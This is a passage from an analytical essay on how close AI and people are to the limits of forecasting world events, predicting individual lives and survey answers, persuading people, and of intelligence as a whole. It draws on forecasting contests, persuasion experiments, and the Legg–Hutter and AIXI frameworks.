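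This shows that the limit for football doesn't apply to geopolitics, but not that skilled forecasters add much to simple methods there, because some of the 0.13 comes from questions that anyone can answer, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Goel and colleagues also checked whether evenly matched teams explained their result. In games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the best market's error was still only about 4% smaller than the simple model's.

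In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and that few real-world tasks do. In many other tasks, they think, the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which researchers have tested separately.

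The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. Elections may well be partly random, but that doesn't show how close people are to the best possible forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor are also unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which leaves some room for interpretation.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason the limit should be at the human level. There is no particular reason evolution would have made people as accurate as possible at forecasting. People also differ greatly in skill, and the best forecasters keep improving. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits were at the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", who consistently beat other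 forecasters, and websites then found better ways to combine many people's predictions.

The history is a good reason to doubt claims that today's best forecasters are at the limit. But we can't infer from it how much room is left, because improvements can continue while each one gets smaller. The reply partly concedes this, saying that there may not be much room to improve and that forecasting is a well-chosen example.

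*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. People had been far from the limit, and speed wasn't the obstacle. The comparison with forecasting world events is imperfect, because an election six months away may not have a precise answer yet. There was good reason to think that protein shapes did, since most proteins that biologists study fold into the same shape every time.

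A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued, like Lorenz, that no amount of intelligence is enough to predict a chaotic system without near-perfect information about its present state. Alexander replied that six-day weather forecasts have still improved a great deal since 1990. Chaos does limit forecasts, but we can't tell from that alone whether forecasters are near the limit.

### AI against the best human forecasters

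Several contests have since compared AI with skilled people. Metaculus pits teams of AI forecasting programs, or "bots", against its professionals on identical questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In its report on the contest of spring 2026, Metaculus gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy:

| Contest | Shared questions | Bots' relative score | 95% interval |
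|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

As a team, the bots had nearly caught up with the professionals, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bots did better on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no questions, although there were too few of each kind to be sure.

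The progress was faster than some expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. That projection was based on ordinary models with a standard prompt, whereas the best bots in the contest combine several models and do extensive research.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In early 2026 the superforecasters were still ahead. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, they scored 80.3 and the best AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 50 on this scale, and one with perfect foresight would score 100.

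Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions for the first time. Market questions are arguably a better test of judgement than ForecastBench's other questions, which are about data series such as share prices, where processing many numbers quickly is an advantage.

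The July comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch calls claims that AI has surpassed superforecasters hypotheses until both answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. His objection is sound, although his company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

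Market questions add another complication because entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, finds that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants clearly beat that price after accounting for how many were tried. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If this is right, their scores may be similar partly because both stayed close to the market price.

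In September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. Bots also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. People took first and second place the previous season. During the summer, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning.

Luck matters a lot in such a contest because it has only about 50 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one bot that finished in the top ten in spring had dropped to 40th at one point in the summer. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best in the world, and the forecasts extend only about four months ahead.

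Some bots have also made money. One developer's bot turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This shows that some prices were wrong, but a bot that forecasts no better than a good human can still profit by quickly checking hundreds of neglected markets. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI is about as good as skilled people at forecasting short-term questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't failed yet, because AI would have to do meaningfully better than trained teams to disprove it.

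### Two scenarios

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes two ways this could continue. In one, AI levels off at or slightly above the level of the best human forecasters, because they were already near the limit. In the other, it keeps improving until it is far ahead of them. He puts the chance of the second at about 70%.

He also makes three guesses at the ceiling, on a scale where an average person scores 0, the best AI 30, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight about 100. Each guess assumes that the best possible AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance:

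| Earlier advance | Ceiling | Average forecast for events that happen | Gain over the market, in Brier points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 0.02 |
| From professional forecasters to an outstanding team | 65 | 56% | 0.03 |
| From the best human chess player to the best engines | 85 | 62% | 0.06 |

The third column assumes that the market's forecast is 50%. An AI would have to know quite a lot to average even 54% on the events that happened. It could do so, for example, by forecasting 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half, if those probabilities were correct. Its expected Brier score would then be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. The last column comes from the same calculation.

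The three ceilings are very rough. Alexander calls parts of the calculation napkin maths and got help with it from AI. The chess-based guess has the weakest support, since nothing connects an advantage of three pawns with knowledge of world events.

*Foresight Arena* reaches a similar range by a different method. It estimates that a forecaster could beat a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points, partly because such markets are well calibrated. But well-calibrated forecasts can still leave a lot of room for improvement, as the example of the 100 questions at 50% shows. The estimate therefore depends on market prices already reflecting most of the useful information.

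### Results that would decide between them

Gains this small are hard to detect. In the example with forecasts of 64% and 36%, the gain would reach twice its standard error after about 190 questions. With the largest of Alexander's ceilings, about 50 would be enough. A single Metaculus Cup could therefore reveal only a very large advantage.

A convincing test would give AI systems and teams of superforecasters the same several hundred questions at the same time. A test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim should use questions about geopolitics, and the superforecasters should have simple tools but no help from an AI forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should at least replace the predictions from 2024.

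If bots take a clear lead over people on the same questions in the next two years, that would also show that people had not been near the limit. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best bots were at about 31 points in July 2026, compared with 36 for the professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. If that continues, bots will reach about 42 by July 2027 and pass 56, the lowest of Alexander's ceilings, in late 2028.

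A plateau would be harder to interpret. AI systems might stop improving before reaching the limit because they all read the same news or make the same mistakes. Models' scores on FrontierMath, for example, levelled off in 2025 and then rose again. As with language models, averaging can reveal avoidable errors. If the average of people's and machines' forecasts reliably beats both, some of their errors are avoidable. Metaculus saw a hint of this in its spring contest, where the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although the difference could be noise.

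Researchers can measure the limit directly in an artificial world. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and count how often each outcome occurs. If one side wins 700 of 1,000 replays, the best forecast from that position is about 70%, and the best expected Brier score is 0.21. They can also change one decision and see how the chances change. This would show how close AI and people come to a known limit, although the result depends on how the players in the replays behave and doesn't measure how predictable real politics is.

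### Better information and better reasoning

Better reasoning can bring a forecaster closer to the ceiling on accuracy, but only better information can raise it. In the test with a best expected score of 0.17, half the questions had a best possible forecast of 50%. Suppose a new opinion poll made it possible to give 80% or 20% on those questions instead. Their irreducible error would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, and the best expected score on the whole test would fall to 0.125. In weather forecasting, too, Zhang and colleagues' extra five days would come from better measurements.

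Skill can still make up for a lot of missing information. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, as Hindustan Times reports.

It is hard to tell which of the two explains AI's recent progress. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* credits large amounts of public and private data. Mantic, a company in the field, gives its system paywalled data. But Jeffrey Liang, who won the September cup, says he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them, so expensive data wasn't necessary to win.

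Metaculus also ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search services, and said any differences in their scores could be noise. This suggests that the choice of search service matters little when they all find much the same public news. We can't tell from this what a bot could do with information the others lack.

Much of the benefit may come from public information that people don't have time to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The bots still can't open some web pages that people can read, which the forecaster takes as a sign that they aren't close to their ceiling. Reading more public information can bring a forecaster much closer to the limit of what can be predicted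 from all of it, but doesn't raise that limit.

Beyond that point, someone has to collect new information, for example by running a poll or interviewing officials. Even this can't reveal a decision a leader hasn't made yet. Some questions may depend more on understanding than on new facts. Alexander suggests a genius at AI and economics could know almost for certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on future laws and elections.

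Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If a trusted AI predicts that colds will become much rarer, building owners may decide not to install air filters, and colds may stay common. The best possible forecast then depends on how people react to it. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

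## Predicting and persuading people

Understanding what people are thinking, predicting what they will do, and changing their minds are separate abilities with different ceilings. The ceiling for prediction depends on how consistent people are and how much chance affects their lives. Tests of understanding have a ceiling wherever someone can establish what a person really believed or felt, but nobody has found a ceiling for persuasion.

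### Asking the same people twice

If you ask people the same survey questions two weeks apart, some of their answers change, even though little has happened in between. We can't expect a model to match answers that people don't repeat themselves. Researchers therefore often divide the model's accuracy by the people's agreement with themselves:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / self-agreement

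*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model could predict the survey answers of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours. The researchers then gave the model the transcript and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person would. The model chose the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, a normalised accuracy of 85%.

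*Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure isn't a raw agreement rate and covers only questionnaires and tasks. The figure doesn't show whether a friend who chatted with the simulated person would notice a difference from the real person.

The 85% also overstates the model's performance because it is measured from zero, while random guessing would get 27% of the answers right. With chance as the baseline and self-agreement as the ceiling, the model's headroom was 23%. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 71%, or about 58% before normalising. With that 58% as the baseline instead of chance, the first model's headroom was about 50%.

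Self-agreement isn't quite the ceiling either. Suppose someone answers "agree" nine times out of ten and "disagree" otherwise, depending on their mood. Two of their answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "agree" is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 110%. If a person's two answers are independent and their views haven't shifted, the best possible accuracy lies between two limits set by the self-agreement A:

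A ≤ ceiling ≤ √A

The ceiling equals A if people are either certain of an answer or torn equally between several. It approaches √A if they have a favourite answer and occasionally pick one of many others. With A at 81.25%, the ceiling is between 81% and 90%, and the model's headroom above chance is between 23% and 34%. If people remembered some of their first answers, they seemed more consistent than they were, so the ceiling is lower.

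Park and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. With the same interviews, it got 69.4% right, hardly more than before, though on a slightly smaller set of questions. Also giving it people's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three points, while removing a random 80% of each interview lowered it by only 2.3 points. The model therefore seems to lack the right facts about each person, since neither a better model nor more interview of the same kind helped much.

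### Averages and individuals

Other researchers have had less success with simulated people, often called digital twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a large study from 2025, reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated. The twins were only modestly more accurate than a language model given no personal information.

Accuracy and correlation can give such different impressions because a model can be accurate just by predicting the most common answer. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time but can't distinguish between any two people.

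The newer analysis by Park and colleagues confirmed this for twins based only on demographic facts. For 200 of the participants, these twins matched a model that knew nothing about the person on 75% of answers, and matched the real person on only 61%. Twins based on both interview and survey data matched the real person on 73%. The participants repeated 80% of their own answers, so the richer data closed almost two thirds of the gap between 61% and 80%.

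The twins did much worse at predicting behaviour. Participants played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and the twins' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information they had. The twins therefore closed little or none of the gap between 0.28 and 0.21. They tended to choose whatever earned the most money, which real people often don't.

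In five psychology experiments, the twins with the richest data typically showed effects 4.9 times as large as real people did, though they were good at predicting which effects would be larger. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, which is another reason to want independent replications.

Groups' answers are easier to predict than individuals', because individual quirks average out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the error as the share of a group's predicted answers that would have to change to match the real survey. On questions the system hadn't seen, from surveys it had been trained on, the error was 4.5%. Assuming that every group answers like the whole country gave an error of 5.6%, so the system's knowledge of groups reduced the error by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining error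 may be sampling error in the survey itself. If 100 people answer a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split, their result misses the true share by about four percentage points on average.

Simulated polls can look more accurate than they are when they are tested on familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A model may remember published polls on the president. Morris, Leff and Enns, who wrote the paper, work with a survey company that has an interest in whether AI can replace respondents, but Pew Research Center also warns that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

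### Predicting the course of a life

The Fragile Families Challenge was a harder test than predicting survey answers two weeks apart. Teams got data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. They used information collected from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and the family's material hardship.

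As *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports, 160 teams took part, and the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model. The simple model used just four variables. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the prediction method.

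Because six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, with up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Some were much more predictable than others, but even for those, the elaborate models typically did little better than an extremely simple one. The result is provisional because the researchers have so far used only half of the families and are keeping the rest for a final check.

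*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* draws on interviews with 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. It also splits the prediction error into irreducible error and learning error, much as one can split a forecaster's Brier score. In Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life*, the researcher Ian Lundberg illustrates irreducible error with a parent's death during the child's teenage years, which nobody could foresee from the family's income. Learning error comes from having a limited number of examples to learn from, and it can be large here. Cantrell and colleagues had over 15,000 variables and only 2,121 families, so hardly any two families looked alike.

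A low score therefore doesn't show that lives are unpredictable. A model trained on more families might learn patterns that nobody can find in a few thousand, and better questions would make some of the "irreducible" error predictable. Very different methods failed on the same families, which suggests that the methods weren't the main problem, but all the teams had the same data and so lacked the same information.

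### Chance and missing information

Births allow a better test, because biologists know roughly how much chance is involved. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which Dutch adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some entries used a survey of about 1,400 people, and the rest used government records on the whole population, with about four million people in the training data.

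The F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) and recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To estimate the ceiling, the researchers simulated people whose age, partnership and wish for children determined whether they tried to conceive. Chance determined how soon they conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth, and whether contraception failed. A model was given all three facts about each person and made the best predictions possible from them. For the survey, it scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

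The best real model scored 0.76 on the survey, compared with 0.64 for predictions based only on people's own statements about whether and when they wanted children. With 0.64 as the baseline, the headroom is between 45% and 60%. These figures are rough because the test included only 395 people. At the lower ceiling, the margins of error overlap, so the model might already be close to the limit.

The simulated ceiling could be too high, because the simulation leaves out break-ups, new relationships and changes of mind. It could also be too low, because the simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as pure chance, and medical tests might reveal some of those differences.

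More data of the same kind wouldn't close the gap. The best model based on government records scored only 0.59, and adding data beyond about 100,000 people improved scores only marginally. It scored lower partly because that data had a smaller share of parents, but it also did worse than the survey model when both made predictions for the same people. A transformer and a language model trained on the records did no better than older methods. The records contain people's incomes, homes and families, but not whether they want a child. Removing the question about wanting a child from two of the survey models lowered their scores substantially.

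Predictions of births are poor partly because of real chance and partly because of missing information, and one good question can improve them more than millions of records can. For grades or eviction, nobody has a comparable simulation of chance, and the Fragile Families results don't show whether chance or missing information matters more.

### AI against debate champions

Persuasion experiments measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four of them, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which one they were chatting with. A control group chatted with an AI about something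 unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table gives the change in opinion compared with the control group, in points:

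| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' gain from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI models' average.

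Much of the AI's lead came from writing faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

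In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues first described AI as nearly three times as effective, and the current figures give a ratio of 3.2. That ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of about 15 pence is much more certain.

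These results apply to paid volunteers typing with strangers. Canvassers presumably work mostly by talking, and a friend or a family doctor may have influence that a stranger doesn't. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, so the experts couldn't use prepared text. A donation of a few pence isn't a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, although *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists their claims about persuasion among those that have already been falsified or soon will be.

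Most of the effect also wore off. Among 2,782 participants asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children did not donate detectably more when they got a new bonus about four and a half months later.

### Looking for a ceiling on persuasion

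The opinion scale ends at 100 and the donations at £1, but those are limits of the measurement. Researchers can find out how persuasive anyone could be by increasing one factor at a time and seeing whether the effect levels off.

Earlier experiments did this with model size. In one, nearly 26,000 people each read a single political message written by one of 24 language models. Persuasiveness appeared to level off as models grew, with the largest barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size. The small models fell behind mainly because they sometimes wrote incoherently or drifted off topic.

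In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Each tenfold increase in training computation made models about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, although this comparison doesn't measure the effect of each extra minute of conversation. Giving the model personal information about the person it was talking to added less than a percentage point.

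The plateau with single messages was therefore at most a limit for one short message, not for persuasion in general, because a different format persuaded people more.

The 2026 study gives a rough dose-response curve for factual claims. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from 37 to 12 and its effect by about 4.2 points. Going from 12 to 37 claims is 1.6 doublings, so if the number of claims was what mattered, each doubling added about 2.6 points. At that rate, the next 2.6 points would take 74 claims, and the 2.6 after that would take 148. The effect would keep growing with more claims, but readers would eventually stop reading them.

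If a later experiment finds that extra claims stop making a chat more persuasive, it would show that more facts in a single chat with a stranger don't move its participants any further on the issues tested, though something else might. The average can also hide differences between people. If one person in five moves 60 points and the others don't move at all, the average levels off at 12 points. The experiment wouldn't show whether a trusted friend could move the other four.

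Repeated conversations are the most obvious thing left to try, since the effect of a single one fades. If the effects of facts, personal stories, a trusted adviser and months of regular contact all levelled off at the same point, that would be much better evidence for a ceiling, though someone might still find a new method.

### Reading beliefs and feelings

The classic test of understanding other minds is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the reader has to keep track of Sally's belief, which is now false. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*.

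Simple tests of this kind are saturated. In a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, both people and language models got nearly all such questions right. GPT-4 also matched or beat people at understanding hints and irony. It did worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless by accident, apparently because it avoided committing to an answer about what the speaker knew. It did well when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely.

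Models have also overtaken people on tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five of these tests, and the models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The remaining 19% may not all be room for improvement, because the correct answers come from experts or a theory of emotion, and real people in those situations might feel something else.

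Questions about what a character believes aren't enough to test how well a model predicts people, because a model can answer them correctly and still get the character's behaviour wrong. In a 2024 test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o was right more than 95% of the time about whether a character knew something, such as that a closed packet of food had gone mouldy. But it was right only about half the time about what the character would do next, such as paying for the packet. Newer models may no longer make this mistake.

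Stories also contain all the necessary clues in a few sentences. In real life, people hide their feelings, misjudge them, and reveal them over months. Asking people whether they felt understood doesn't solve the problem, because their ratings partly depend on how much the AI writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write shorter and slower messages, these ratings fell by 6.8 points out of 100, although the underlying models were just as capable.

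Psychologists have a better method, called empathic accuracy. They film a conversation and play it back to one of the speakers, who pauses it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling and writes it down. Other people watch the film and guess what the speaker was thinking at each of those moments. An AI model could make the same guesses. If the speaker went through the film again two weeks later, the agreement between the two accounts would give a noise ceiling, as it does for survey answers.

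## Whether intelligence as a whole has a measurable limit

Proving theorems, folding shirts and recognizing other people's feelings have different limits, if they have any. To measure how far AI is from the limit of intelligence as a whole, someone would first have to combine all such tasks into one score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a score in 2007. It has a provable maximum, but nobody can use the score to measure how close an AI system is to it.

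### A score for every possible task

The Legg–Hutter score is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate. An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return, such as a person or a program. The tasks include simple games, but also changing environments with other agents in them. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

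The sum covers all tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect on task μ, scaled between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count far more than complicated ones. The tasks need weights because infinitely many of them can't all count equally.

Even the best possible agent doesn't get a perfect score. Suppose there were only two tasks. In each, the agent has to choose one of two doors and can't go back. The prize is behind the left door in one task and the right door in the other, and the agent can't tell which task it is facing. If the program for the left-door task is three bits shorter, that task counts eight times as much. An agent that goes left then gets 8/9 of a perfect score, and no agent can do better.

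AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, applies the same reasoning to all tasks. It starts with every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, and treats simpler descriptions as more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the descriptions that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then calculates each plan's average reward across all the descriptions, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the first step of the best plan. AIXI tries something new whenever the expected benefit of what it might learn is greater than the reward it expects to give up, so it doesn't need a separate rule for exploring.

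AIXI maximises the average that the score measures, so no agent can have a higher score. But other agents can beat it at particular tasks. In the example with the doors, an agent that always goes right does better whenever the prize is on the right. Genewein and colleagues also note that AIXI is a learning method, so it is fair to compare AIXI with a model's design and training procedure, or to compare the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

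### Why the maximum gives no distance

Calculating headroom requires a ceiling and a current score, and nobody can compute either for intelligence as a whole. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes a task, and AIXI would have to consider infinitely many descriptions. Researchers have designed algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

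The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the tasks. In another language, the program for the right-door task might be the shorter one by three bits. The agent that goes left would then score 1/9 instead of 8/9. The maximum would still be 8/9, so the same agent's headroom would be 7/9 instead of zero.

Theorists often ignore this problem because any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. But each bit of that program can change a task's weight by a factor of two, so a 1,000-bit program can change the weight by a factor of up to 2^1000. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice.

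If the score instead counted only the tasks people care about, it would be closer to what most people mean by intelligence, but someone would have to choose the tasks, and many of the proofs about AIXI would no longer apply. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that nobody can reduce general intelligence to a single quantity without making an arbitrary choice. AI is likely to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, even within one field. If one system is better at chess and another at diagnosing diseases, which one ranks higher depends on how much each skill counts.

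*SuperARC* presents a test that avoids human-centred questions by using the same mathematics of short descriptions. It measures how well a model condenses data and predicts what comes next. Leading language models are still far from superintelligence on this test, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*. Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, the test gives results for real systems. But these results measure intelligence as a whole only if intelligence consists of compressing data, which many researchers would dispute.

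### Limits for any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score, without trying to calculate it, to picture intelligence as a continuous scale that ends at AIXI. Human-level AI, which they define as roughly matching the median person on most mental tasks, is somewhere below the top, and superintelligence is higher up. To count as superintelligent, an AI would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

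Their table of fundamental limits lists what would still constrain such a system. Besides the speed of light and Landauer's minimum energy, physics limits how fast a computer can work (Bremermann's limit) and how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy (the Bekenstein bound). Logic sets limits too. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits what anyone can predict or control. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and experiments that can't be simulated accurately have to run in real time.

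None of these limits is obviously at the level of human ability. Genewein and colleagues predict that AI, at least in the form of large groups of systems working together, is unlikely to level off there. They point to advantages that grow with computing power: a computer can think faster, hold more in working memory, make exact copies of an experienced system, and share what one copy learns with all the others. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, though they don't know how much capability each tenfold increase will add.

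This is a good argument that AI could do more work than any human organisation, but a weaker argument that a single AI system will understand things no person could. A thousand copies of a system can read a thousand papers at once, but if a proof depends on an idea none of them can have, more copies won't help.

### Six ceilings

AI could also stop improving long before it reaches any fundamental limit. Ord, writing about AI systems that help to build their successors, distinguishes six ceilings:

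| What sets the ceiling | Why progress could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner has to do experiments, and can't predict everything or win every unfair game |
| Available resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may get much less out of its computing power than another method could |
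| Training data | There is little data on some skills, especially those that people can't put into words |
| The starting system | Its weaknesses may halt progress before any of the other ceilings |

Reaching a lower ceiling doesn't show how far away the higher ones are. If neural networks stopped improving, researchers might get further with a different method, just as the transformer overtook the LSTM. A system held back by a lack of nursing data could keep improving at mathematics.

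Ord argues that an AI that keeps improving itself could stop at any of the lower ceilings, so two such systems might end up with very different abilities. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that such an AI would end up all-knowing or perfectly rational.

Slower progress doesn't have to mean that a ceiling is near, because the speed of improvement may also have a limit. Each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord's examples range from seconds, for revising the software around a model, to decades, for developing a new generation of chip-making machines. Suppose each round doubles a system's capability, and the rounds shorten from 12 months to six and then to three, but can't get any shorter. Growth speeds up at first and then settles at one doubling every three months. Progress is then slower than someone expecting further acceleration would have predicted, but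 still faster than at the start.

### What levelling test scores can show

A more pessimistic view is that intelligence itself has an upper limit, and that AI benchmark scores are levelling off because models are approaching it.

The main problem with this thesis is that a score with a maximum of 100% has to level off even if ability keeps rising. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows the usual S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If x starts at 0 and ability rises by one unit a year, the model's score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99% over five years. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to about one, although ability rises at a constant rate. On questions that are five units harder, the same model's score would rise from under 1% to 50% over the same period.

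GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 3% on the unsolved Erdős problems, which fits this explanation much better than the idea that the model is close to a limit of intelligence.

Scores that level off far below 100% would be more interesting, but the study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues can't support the thesis either, because its index uses the best score so far as the ceiling. A plateau in current models' scores could come from any of Ord's six ceilings or from faulty questions.

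Better evidence would come from open-ended tasks without a maximum score. If systems with very different designs and training data all stopped at the same level, and more computing power didn't help any of them, a common limit would be a plausible explanation. Today's leading models can't provide this evidence, because nearly all of them are transformers trained on much the same text.

### Diminishing returns to reasoning

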